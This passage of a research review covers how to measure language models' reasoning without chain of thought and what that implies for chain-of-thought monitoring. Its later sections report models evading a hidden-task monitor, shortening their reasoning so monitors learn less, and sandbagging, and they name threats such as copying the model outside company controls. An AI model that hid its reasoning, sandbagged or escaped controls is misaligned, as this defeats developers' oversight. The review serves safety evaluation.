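To get a usable measure of direct accuracy in mathematics, Greenblatt assembled 907 problems from less exposed sources. Around 600 come from the state and national rounds of MATHCOUNTS, a US middle-school competition, and about 250 come from Hungarian high-school competitions. Around 40 come from the most recent HMMT, which took place after the models' training data ended. He had already used these problems in the filler-token and repeated-question tests described earlier.

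His best guess is that most of the problems are in the models' training data, but usually in documents where the answer isn't next to the question. He also thinks AI companies are less likely to have trained models specifically on problems this obscure or this easy.

The difficulty check supports him. Within each of the three sources, Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4 became steadily less accurate as problems got harder, and their accuracy was similar on problems of similar difficulty from different sources. The HMMT problems matter most because the models can't have memorized them. If the older problems were heavily contaminated, the models should have done worse on HMMT than on older problems of the same difficulty. But with only 40 problems and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 8 points, so this comparison would miss a moderate difference.

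Another weakness of the set is that Opus 4.5 extracted the problems and answers from PDF files, and nobody seriously checked its work. Greenblatt thinks fewer than 98% of the answers in the key are likely to be correct. With reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of all the problems and 97.6% of those in the easier part of the difficulty scale. The 97.6% score limits how many of the easier problems can have a wrong answer in the key, but it is weaker evidence about the harder ones.

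Most of the problems are also easy and heavy on arithmetic, needing little insight beyond basic algebra, so the 45-point gap for Opus 4.5 applies to fairly routine mathematics. Greenblatt keeps the set private and shares it on request, which protects it from future contamination but makes errors harder for others to find.

### Changing the numbers

Another way to rule out memorized answers is to change the question so that the old answer is wrong. GSM8K-Hard, a set of problems with larger numbers from *PAL* (2022), shows why the size of the new numbers matters.

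If contamination were the main reason for high scores on GSM8K, changing the numbers should lower D more than C and widen the gap. In Sprague and colleagues' results for GPT-4o Mini, the gap instead shrank from 61.4 points on GSM8K to 39.9 on GSM8K-Hard. But GSM8K-Hard is a poor test of memorization, because its larger numbers made the arithmetic harder in both conditions and chain-of-thought accuracy fell by 42 points.

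Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tried to keep the arithmetic equally difficult. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates in which the names and numbers could vary, kept the numbers in ranges close to the originals, and generated 50 versions of each question. They then tested 25 models with chain of thought. For 21 of them, accuracy on the original questions was near the top of the range of scores on the 50 new versions, as expected if the models had seen the originals. The drop from the original questions to the new versions was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Changing numbers lowered accuracy more than changing names.

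Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation, but they also make the stronger claim that current models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are incapable of genuine logical reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) dispute this claim in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They retested 20 of the open-weight models and accounted for the 5,000 questions not being independent, since all versions of a question share a template. Only eight models showed a significant change in performance.

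They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, despite the attempt to match them. After they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

GSM-Symbolic is therefore modest evidence of contamination in a few older models. The other 12 models could still be contaminated. With 100 original questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected. Długosz and colleagues did not test any model above 30 billion parameters or any of the current leading models.

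Templates also leave the structure of each question intact, so a model could remember how to solve it and only have to redo the arithmetic. This probably matters little for direct answers. In Sprague and colleagues' tests, even a full written plan raised GPT-4o Mini's direct accuracy on GSM8K by only 6.5 points, and a remembered plan is unlikely to help more.

### Writing new questions

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write GSM1k, an entirely new set of questions in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with an estimated number of steps and had to write new problems with the same number of steps.

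The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second person solved each one without seeing the answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After a quality audit, they removed more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

They then checked that the two sets were equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, also did about equally well on both.

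Some models did up to 8 points worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families tended to lose accuracy at almost every size, while the leading models of the time lost little or none. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This points to memorization, though *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that such a drop could also come from imperfect matching between the two benchmarks or from models adapting to GSM8K's surface style. The tests on people make a difference in difficulty unlikely, but they don't rule out an effect of style.

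Memorization did not account for most of what these models could do. Phi-2 lost 6 points on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Mistral Large was the only model in its family with no sign of a drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models learn to reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones.

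This reassuring result is less useful for measuring the gap, however, because Zhang and colleagues, like Mirzadeh and colleagues, let the models reason before answering. By the formula above, contamination adds m(100 − A) points to a true accuracy of A, which is very little when A is high. Suppose a model truly scores 95% with chain of thought and 45% directly, and has memorized 20% of the GSM8K answers.

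| | New questions | GSM8K | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| Direct answer | 45% | 56% | 11 points |

With sets of about 1,200 and 1,300 questions, the difference between the chain-of-thought scores has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so evaluators could not distinguish the first row from no contamination. Yet the same memorized answers would shrink the gap between chain-of-thought and direct accuracy from 50 points to 40. A strong model that passes these tests with chain of thought may therefore still have a badly inflated direct score. To check, evaluators have to test the model on both the old and the new questions in the direct condition.

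### Excluding facts that appear together

Rewriting works well for arithmetic, where changing the numbers changes the answer. Questions that combine real facts need other precautions. For example, a test might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984, then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But she is American, and a lot of text mentions her alongside the United States, so the model could get the answer from that association without working out the year.

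Yang and colleagues (2024) exclude questions whose first and last entities may have appeared together in training, as well as questions that models could guess from how common an answer is. On the remaining questions, the best models could combine about 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the middle entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Models can evidently combine some facts without writing out intermediate steps, but an average over all the questions would have hidden how much this depends on the kind of fact.

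How reliably an evaluator can rule out memorized answers depends on how well they know the training data. Developers of commercial models rarely disclose this data, and even a public dataset is hard to search for every wording of a fact. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans think this difficulty prevents strong conclusions about how much of a model's success on real facts comes from memory.

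An easier test is to leave out part of the question. For example, Balesni and colleagues ask who founded the record label of a band called The Centurians. If a model gives the right name when asked who founded The Centurians, or who founded the record label of an unnamed band, it doesn't need both steps. They dropped questions that a model could answer when shortened this way, and questions where it couldn't give both facts when asked for them separately. Many of the 19 models still scored zero in most question categories when answering directly, but most got at least some answers right with chain of thought in half or more of the categories.

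Testing a model on shortened questions doesn't detect every kind of memorization. A model that has memorized the answer to the full question may fail on the shortened forms even though it isn't combining facts. A strong association between the first and last entities also doesn't prove that the model relies on it. Balesni and colleagues cite interpretability research on Claude 3.5 Haiku that found both two-step circuits and shortcuts in the same network. Excluding every question with such an association may therefore remove some that the model answers by taking both steps.

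*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* describes Greenblatt's n-hop questions, which link facts through numbers. This reduces the risk that a model has memorized the answer, because few documents are likely to connect uranium's atomic number with an Academy Award winner.

### Teaching invented facts

The surest way to keep an answer out of the training data is to make up the facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans invented 693 chains of three names, each made up of a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The test question is where Russ's spouse was born.

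They taught these facts to Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. They divided the chains into two groups:

- For 450 chains, the models trained on both single facts and on the combined question, answered once with reasoning and once without.
- For the other 243, the models trained only on the two single facts, and the combined questions became the test.

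The first group gives the models a chance to learn to combine facts, and the second tests whether they can do so with facts they have never seen combined. With 30 wordings of each question, the training set had 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 examples.

All four models learned the single facts essentially perfectly and answered the test questions with good accuracy when they could reason, but they scored no better than chance when answering directly. For the two open-weight models, Balesni and colleagues allowed only names that were valid answers, so unreadable replies can't explain the result. They also checked these models for partial knowledge and found that they gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken at random from another question.

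Balesni and colleagues tested whether direct accuracy was at chance because the network stored facts in the wrong order across its layers. A network can look up Hay's birthplace only after it has found that Russ's spouse is Hay, so it has to store the spouse fact in an earlier layer than the birthplace fact. Random placement alone would not explain the result, since about half the pairs would then be in the right order and accuracy should have been around 50%. For the test, the researchers trained only the early layers of Llama on the first facts and only later layers on the second. Direct accuracy remained at chance, even when they added a training signal that rewarded the network for representing the spouse's name in a middle layer.

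### When models could combine the new facts

In other versions of the experiment, however, Llama could answer some questions directly when both facts appeared in the same training document. Adding a few personal details between the two facts made little difference. Putting facts about three other couples between them lowered accuracy, and with ten other couples, accuracy fell back to chance.

Success in this version is ambiguous because a model trained on documents that mention both Russ and Showing may learn to associate the two directly, which is the shortcut Yang and colleagues tried to exclude. Llama also succeeded on some questions without fine-tuning when Balesni and colleagues put the facts in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other couples. It couldn't have memorized an association in that test, but it didn't have to recall anything either.

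The clearest success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model already knew from its ordinary training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Because Hassan-Virtanen is fictional, no text can have linked her to Odersky, so the model cannot have memorized the answer.

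Across 17 sets of invented facts, Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones. Answering directly, it got about 20% of the combined questions right. If it recalls the two facts independently, it knew both for about 0.99 × 65% = 64% of the questions, so it combined roughly a third of the pairs it knew. This is far from reliable, but it shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can take two steps without writing the first one down, contrary to what the experiment with two invented facts would suggest on its own.

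### Why invented facts can make models look worse than they are

Balesni and colleagues don't have a full explanation for the difference, but they suspect it has to do with the entity in the middle. When a model learns who Russ is married to, it learns to produce the name Hay as an answer. To find Hay's birthplace, it has to use Hay as the starting point of another lookup, and the internal representation it uses to produce the name may not work for that. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then processes it like any other word. A real entity such as Scala appears in many texts in both roles, which may be why the model could use it.

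Two experiments from 2026 fit this idea. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the training text also included facts that skipped the middle person, such as the birthday of a person's friend without the friend's name. For the rest, it included only single facts.

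With the best mixture of training text, a model answered 76% of new two-hop questions about people from the first group and 1% of those about people from the second. It recalled 82% of the second group's single facts. In another version, it recalled 97% of them but did no better on the two-hop questions. Since one network produced both scores, a lack of layers can't explain the failure, and larger versions of GPT-2 did no better on the second group. The two groups differed in how they had appeared in training.

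Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found the same limit in a standard transformer, which answered almost no two-hop questions whose middle entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. They then built looped transformers that pass the middle entity to the second loop in the format of an ordinary input token. Two of the three designs answered these questions almost perfectly when trained only to predict answers. When they trained such a network to predict every token, as in ordinary language model training, its accuracy rose and then declined. The right format for the middle entity seems to help a lot but isn't enough under ordinary training.

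Small models may also fail at things that larger ones can do. In *Physics of Language Models*, the modest two-hop success described earlier appeared only in the largest runs and mostly disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. A failure by GPT-2 or an 8-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about models many times larger.

### Choosing checks for each kind of error

Balesni and colleagues use their results to warn of two errors that can affect any test of direct answering. Memorization and shortcuts produce spurious successes, in which a model seems to reason but doesn't, while artificial set-ups produce spurious failures, in which it seems unable to do something it can do under more natural conditions. Guarding against one error can increase the other, as happened when the researchers replaced real facts with invented ones.

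| What could mislead | Effect on direct accuracy | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized test questions | Too high | Compare accuracy across difficulty levels, then use new questions or new numbers |
| First and last entities that often appear together | Too high | Exclude such pairs, or make up at least one of the facts |
| Answers the model can guess from part of the question | Too high | Ask the question with one part missing |
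| Facts the model doesn't know | Too low | Ask for each fact on its own |
| Unclear questions or a wrong answer key | Too low | Check that chain-of-thought accuracy is high |
| Facts learned in an unusual way | Too low | Use a real fact for at least one step, or put the facts in the prompt |
| A test model that is too small | Too low | Repeat the test on the models of interest |

If a question relies on an invented fact, a correct direct answer is strong evidence that the model can combine facts without chain of thought, because it can't have memorized the answer. A wrong answer may only reflect how the model learned the invented fact. If all the facts are real, a correct direct answer may come from memory. A wrong one is hard to attribute to anything but a failure to combine the facts, provided the model knows each fact and answers correctly with chain of thought.

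An evaluator can test direct answering on questions with one invented fact and on comparable questions with two real ones, then treat the scores as rough limits on the model's ability to combine facts it has learned. If the model answers 20% of the first set correctly and 50% of the second, its ability probably lies in between. If the two scores are close, neither memorization nor the artificial set-up can have affected them much.

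## What the measurement says about unwritten reasoning

Once an evaluator has ruled out memorized answers and hidden working, direct accuracy estimates how much a model can work out inside the network. This unwritten reasoning is invisible to a chain-of-thought monitor, which Korbak and colleagues describe as an automated system that reads a model's written reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block a flagged response, replace it with a safer one or review it in more depth.

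A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can catch a bad plan only if the model writes the plan down. Training usually doesn't grade the reasoning, so it doesn't directly reward hiding a plan there. Even a model that tends to hide its plans would have to write out any plan too long to work out without writing, but this protection weakens as models learn to do more without writing.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), accepts this limit. He writes that monitoring may never reveal bad tendencies that work without a chain of thought, but that it can allow developers to "monitor exactly the capability increase from reasoning". The accuracy gap measures that increase and does not include anything the model can already do when answering directly.

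Schulz (2025) uses the same division to propose a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer would first show that the model has no dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, then show that a monitor would detect any that the chain of thought adds. Direct accuracy is relevant to the first part, but the second also requires tests of the monitor.

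When a model has high direct accuracy, an overseer who finds nothing suspicious in its written reasoning has less reason to conclude that nothing suspicious happened. High direct accuracy doesn't make a model deceptive, though, and a model that can do without written reasoning may still write it honestly.

### Why the gap alone is a poor proxy

Suppose an evaluator tests three hypothetical models on the same problems. The last column assumes that each model can solve with chain-of-thought every problem it can solve directly.

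| Model | Direct (D) | Chain of thought (C) | Gap | Share of its solvable problems that it solves directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 20% | 60% | 40 | 33% |
| Birch | 60% | 95% | 35 | 63% |
| Cedar | 20% | 25% | 5 | 80% |

An overseer has the most to fear from Birch, which solves three times as many problems without writing as either Ash or Cedar. Someone who took a large gap as reassurance would miss this, treating Ash and Birch as about equally safe and worrying most about Cedar. Cedar's gap is small because writing hardly helps it, and it solves no more problems without writing than Ash does.

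The last column has a narrower use, which is to estimate what share of a model's abilities it could use without visible reasoning. Cedar's 80% is high, but Cedar can solve very few of the problems to begin with, so an overseer would still prefer it to Birch if the problems stood for dangerous tasks.

Direct-answer accuracy gives most of the information about a model's unwritten reasoning, if the reader knows how hard the problems are. A score of 60% on two-step sums would be no cause for concern, but the same score on olympiad problems would mean that the model can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. Scores on different problem sets can't be compared without a common scale of difficulty.

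### Converting accuracy into human solving time

One such scale is the time a person would need. Greenblatt takes the method from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, and applies it to mathematics problems answered without chain of thought:

1. Estimate how long a person would take to solve each problem.
2. Record whether the model solves each one when it has to answer at once.
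3. Fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from nearly 100% on very quick problems to nearly 0% on very long ones.
4. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's time horizon.

If h is the horizon and k is the slope of the curve, the predicted accuracy on a problem that takes a person t minutes is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(k × log₂(t/h))).

The logarithm is the number of times the horizon must double to reach t. With a horizon of 3 minutes and a slope of 1 per doubling, a 6-minute problem is one doubling above the horizon, so the predicted accuracy is 1/(1 + e), or 27%. A 12-minute problem is two doublings above it, so the predicted accuracy is 12%.

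In his filler-token experiments, Greenblatt used this time scale to compare how much different models gained from seeing a problem several times. Gains in accuracy are harder to compare, because going from 40% to 50% may be a bigger or smaller improvement than going from 20% to 25%, depending on how many problems of each difficulty the set contains. Most models that benefited at all gained around 0.4 doublings on the time scale, which lengthens a 3-minute horizon to about 4 minutes (2^0.4 is about 1.3).

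| Time a person needs | Accuracy, 3-minute horizon | Accuracy after an uplift of 0.4 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 88% | 92% |
| 1.5 minutes | 73% | 80% |
| 3 minutes | 50% | 60% |
| 6 minutes | 27% | 35% |
| 12 minutes | 12% | 17% |

The same uplift adds 10 percentage points on 3-minute problems and about 4 on 45-second ones, so a comparison in percentage points could make a constant benefit appear to vary between models. Greenblatt thinks models become able to use repeats at a fairly sharp threshold of ability and then all gain about the same amount. The gain from filler grows more gradually and levels off at a similar size. He hopes that a doubling means the same thing at every level of ability, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

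In December 2025, Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes when answering math problems directly, and that the horizon of leading models had been doubling about every nine months.

### How far to trust the estimated times

The human times in these figures are estimates from Opus 4.5, which had 4,000 tokens to think about how long the median AIME participant would need for each problem. Greenblatt considers the estimates roughly reasonable but would prefer real human times.

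If every time estimate is half the true time, the horizon is also half what it should be, but the uplift of 0.4 doublings and the nine-month doubling time stay the same because both depend only on ratios between horizons. An error that grows with difficulty would change both figures. For example, if each doubling in estimated time corresponded to one and a half doublings in human time, the uplift would be 0.6 doublings and the horizon would double every six months.

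Random errors in the ratings mostly flatten the curve, because some problems rated at 6 minutes really take 2. The ratings may also be circular, since Opus 4.5 rated problems that it then had to solve. If it rated a problem as quick because it could answer it easily, its ratings would fit its own results better than other solvers' results.

The scale also fails for very weak and very strong models. Greenblatt left GPT-3.5, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5 out of his plot of the uplift in doublings because his set had too few problems that take less than half a minute, and he doubted that Opus 4.5 could rate such problems meaningfully. If a very strong model solves most of the longest problems in a set, its horizon lies beyond them, and the evaluator has to extrapolate.

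A horizon of 3.5 minutes is a label for difficulty, and even with perfect timings it would not mean that the network does 3.5 minutes of human thinking. People solve competition problems on paper, writing down intermediate results, and they spend much of their time on arithmetic that a network can partly do in parallel. The horizon doesn't count serial steps either, which is how Opus 4.5 could be well ahead of Opus 4 in mathematics but behind it on n-hop questions.

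A more recent measurement found a difference too large for many of these doubts to explain. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured a direct-answer horizon on competition mathematics of 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's horizon is 8.6 times as long, a difference of about 3.1 doublings, which would have taken more than two years at the pace Greenblatt had found.

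AISI had limited time for testing and warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. By a rough estimate, though, contamination would have to be severe to account for most of the jump from Sol. Assuming a slope of 1 per doubling, a model with Sol's horizon would solve about 4% of 31-minute problems, so it would need to have memorized nearly half the answers to reach Astra's 50%. If Astra had memorized a fifth of them, its true accuracy at 31 minutes would be 37.5% and its horizon about 22 minutes, still six times Sol's.

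### The limit set by architecture

All these tests measure what a model managed to do, and it might have done more with a better prompt or a different set of problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead calculate the maximum number of operations a network could perform in sequence before it has to produce something people can read.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations rather than layers, because designs differ in what they put into a layer. They treat the network as a circuit in which each gate does one simple thing, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output, which is the number of steps the calculation would take if unlimited processors shared the work.

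Many circuits can compute the same function, so they define a network's depth as that of the shallowest circuit that isn't unreasonably large. Without a limit on size, a giant table of every possible input and its answer would make almost any computation look shallow. They then mark the readable points, which in an ordinary transformer are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one set of readable points and the next.

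Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper limit on the minimum depth, and the network itself is such a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time, and then their sums. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

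| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up | Set negatives to zero | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. The first layer has nothing to add up because there is only one input.

The same method gives much larger numbers for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. T is the number of tokens in the context, and the last column uses the longest context each model supports.

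| Model | Formula | Upper limit on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Depth grows slowly with model size and context length in this family. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Doubling the largest model's context, whether with a longer problem or with filler, adds only 20 steps to a depth of more than 11,000.

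Working out these limits by hand can take several hours for a new design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that does it in seconds, but it overestimates the Gemma depths by about 28%. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active at a time. Each layer of such a model contains many small subnetworks, and only a few of them run for each token. The program gave a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B.

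They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary models of similar size, which makes sense because the subnetworks sit side by side. But they compare only one such model, which has 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens. The short context explains little of the difference, since the formula in the table shows that it would take only 128 steps off Gemma 3 12B. A developer could make a mixture-of-experts model deeper by giving it many more layers.

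### What unreadable intermediate states would change

These limits are modest because an ordinary transformer has to turn its results into a token after every forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out what happens to the depth when a design relaxes that requirement:

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | With the number of layers, and very slowly with the length of the context |
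| Recurrent layers, which pass a hidden state from each token to the next | With the number of layers plus the number of tokens |
| Latent chain of thought, made of hidden states instead of words | With the number of layers multiplied by the number of reasoning steps |
| Lasting memory that people cannot read | Without limit, because each stored item can build on earlier ones |

A model as deep as Gemma 3 27B that took 1,000 reasoning steps in hidden states would have a depth of about 11.7 million. If people could reliably translate those hidden states into words, each step would count as readable and the depth would fall to roughly that of one pass. The result therefore depends mostly on what the evaluator accepts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, and considering whether training pushed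 the text towards human language or away from it. They admit that both require judgement.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has published a version that settles this before training starts. It is the measure by Sheffield and colleagues mentioned in the first section. A point in the network counts as readable if it produces text, or another medium people understand, that the model first learned to produce by imitating human examples. It does not count if the developer adds invented tokens to the vocabulary, retrains the model to use its tokens as a code for hidden states, or adjusts the network by passing training signals back through the tokens. Anyone who knows the design and the training plan can apply these rules.

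Redwood's measure still counts a chain of thought as readable if it becomes garbled during ordinary training, so the measure can stay low while a monitor loses track of what the model is doing. Redwood accepts this drawback because a rule requiring legible text might push companies to train their models to write reasoning that merely looks clean.

Redwood also allows each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, which lets one gate do the work of several. Under these rules, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490. The network is the same in both calculations, so depths are comparable only when one set of rules produced them. For a standard transformer, Redwood gives a rough formula:

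depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17),

where the width is the number of values in a hidden state and each logarithm is rounded up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a context of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the exact count.

The looped transformers described earlier fall between the extremes. Running the whole stack of layers k times before each token multiplies the depth by k. Two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120, but the design allows many more passes.

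### What a limit on depth leaves open

Gemma 3 27B's depth of 11,662 rules out computations that need a longer sequence of operations, but it doesn't guarantee that the network can carry out any particular shorter one. It also doesn't mean that the model can take 11,662 steps of reasoning. Most of the operations are rounds of addition inside matrix multiplications, and nobody knows how many of them a network needs to recall a fact or choose between two plans.

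If the evaluator has ruled out memorized answers and hidden working, a correct direct answer proves that the model can reach it without writing out its reasoning. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the model can't, because it may only mean that the model hasn't learned how. The small GPT-2 models, for example, had enough layers for two-hop questions but not the right training.

Depth can also include operations that have little to do with reasoning. Redwood Research found an unusually high depth for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that repeatedly normalises small groups of numbers in every layer. These operations add about 12,200 steps, yet each set works on only 16 numbers and involves nothing the model has learned. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition of depth. Without these operations, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter.

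Models' ability to answer directly has grown much faster than their depth. Redwood estimates from the trend in open-weight models that the depth of ordinary transformers increases by a factor of about 1.22 a year, or doubles every three to four years. The time horizon Greenblatt measured doubled every nine months. If the leading companies' models followed a similar trend in depth, most of the improvement up to 2025 must have come from networks making better use of the layers they had.

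GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret because OpenAI has not published its design. Redwood quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Since OpenAI's other recent models may have been no deeper than GPT-4, Redwood thinks Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Redwood considers greater depth a plausible and significant cause of the loss of monitorability.

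The evidence doesn't settle this. AISI's estimate of the time horizon rose 8.6-fold from Sol to Astra, but no one has established how much a given increase in depth should lengthen the horizon. Astra also has greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and OpenAI is quite confident that architecture is not specifically responsible for that change. Astra's ability to do without a chain of thought grew along with that control, but OpenAI has not ruled out architecture as a cause of the growth in that ability.

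### How Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview

Developers have begun to address opaque reasoning in their published risk assessments. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) considers whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out complex harmful tasks without revealing this in its reasoning text. It also considers whether the model could work out that it was being tested without writing this down, which would undermine the tests.

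Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of how it reasons, and it does not consider reading that account a reliable way to detect harmful intent in general. It defends the weaker claim that if information is missing from the reasoning text, the model probably isn't using the text to think about it at length, so any thinking about it has to fit inside forward passes.

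The company offers several pieces of evidence:

- Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon in mathematics is much longer with chain of thought than without.
- Its performance on software tasks improves when it can use more computation.
- Paraphrasing its reasoning did not reduce performance on mathematics problems, so the wording seems to carry no hidden code. Redwood Research explains that this test compared base models fine-tuned on the original reasoning with ones fine-tuned on paraphrases.
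- Filler tokens help it only to a limited extent, and the computation they allow is almost entirely parallel.

Anthropic concludes from this that it has fairly strong reason to expect Mythos Preview to be significantly worse at covert tasks than at open ones when the tasks benefit from sequential reasoning.

The comparison of time horizons is the weakest part of the public case, because Anthropic gives neither number. A long horizon with reasoning and a much shorter one without it show only that there is a gap, and Birch has a large gap too. Readers would learn more about what the model can do without writing out its reasoning from the direct-answer horizon alone. Anthropic withheld some of the text at this point as proprietary.

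Anthropic says it has no broad set of tests to show which of the dangerous tasks its models can do without extended thinking. It also says that in 8% of training episodes, a technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to the reasoning text, and that it doesn't know whether this changed how the model reasons.

The report treats secret-keeping as a separate ability. A model may need no written reasoning for a task and still reveal its purpose while writing about something else. In SHADE-Arena, a test where the model must complete a hidden task alongside an ordinary one, Mythos Preview escaped detection in about 3.8% of the runs with long chains of thought, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Direct accuracy does not measure this ability, so a low D would not rule out a model that can reason in writing and leave out the incriminating part.

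### OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra

Five months later, OpenAI reported a much larger change. When its researchers prevented Astra from reasoning, the range of tasks it could do was "greatly expanded compared to prior models", according to its system card. This included tasks that require an immediate number, so Astra could not move its reasoning into the visible reply or into calls to other software.

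OpenAI regards this ability as a concern because a monitor with no reasoning to read has to judge the model by its actions. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning, but a model with reasoning switched on can still use the ability by writing very little.

When OpenAI tested Astra without telling it to evade monitoring, it wrote shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often left them empty or nearly empty. This accounted for most of the drop in how well a monitor could infer its behaviour from its reasoning. In several tests, the difference largely disappeared when the two models' chains were equally long. OpenAI suggests that Astra is less inclined, and has less need, to put its reasoning into words.

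These results are the best evidence so far that direct ability matters in practice, but they can't show that it caused the shorter reasoning, because training that favoured brief answers could have produced both. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so it thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without a chain of thought. Astra can do more tasks this way than Sol could.

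A few days after the release, Pachocki concluded more broadly that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, which had been its main bet for checking whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. He gives three causes: reasoning increasingly mixes with communication that developers have to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they are becoming much more capable without writing out their reasoning.

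### From test problems to covert planning

These measurements use mathematics and trivia as proxies for quite different tasks. A model that can't solve a ten-minute competition problem without writing out its reasoning might still be able to plan a deception without doing so, if deception takes less work. Anthropic concedes that none of its tests directly measure the tasks it worries about.

Redwood Research replies that the most serious of those tasks seem to need a lot of serial thought. Its examples include setting up a copy of the model outside the company's controls, and behaving well throughout training to gain power later. A model can consider many strategies in parallel, but it probably has to develop one of them through revisions that each build on the last.

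Complexity theory gives this some support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result on Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing a series of actions with partly random outcomes. If widely believed conjectures hold, no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve the general planning problem for these processes. Like the other theoretical results, this gives no estimate of how long a plan has to be before a particular model must write it down.

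Some harmful behaviour needs little planning. Anthropic gives the example of subtle sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Recognising a test and choosing a slightly worse answer may take only a step or two, so a model that does poorly on hard mathematics without written reasoning may still be able to sandbag. Watching the model's actions doesn't help much either. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be noticeable, but says sandbagging is hard to tell from a real lack of ability unless a monitor can also read the reasoning.

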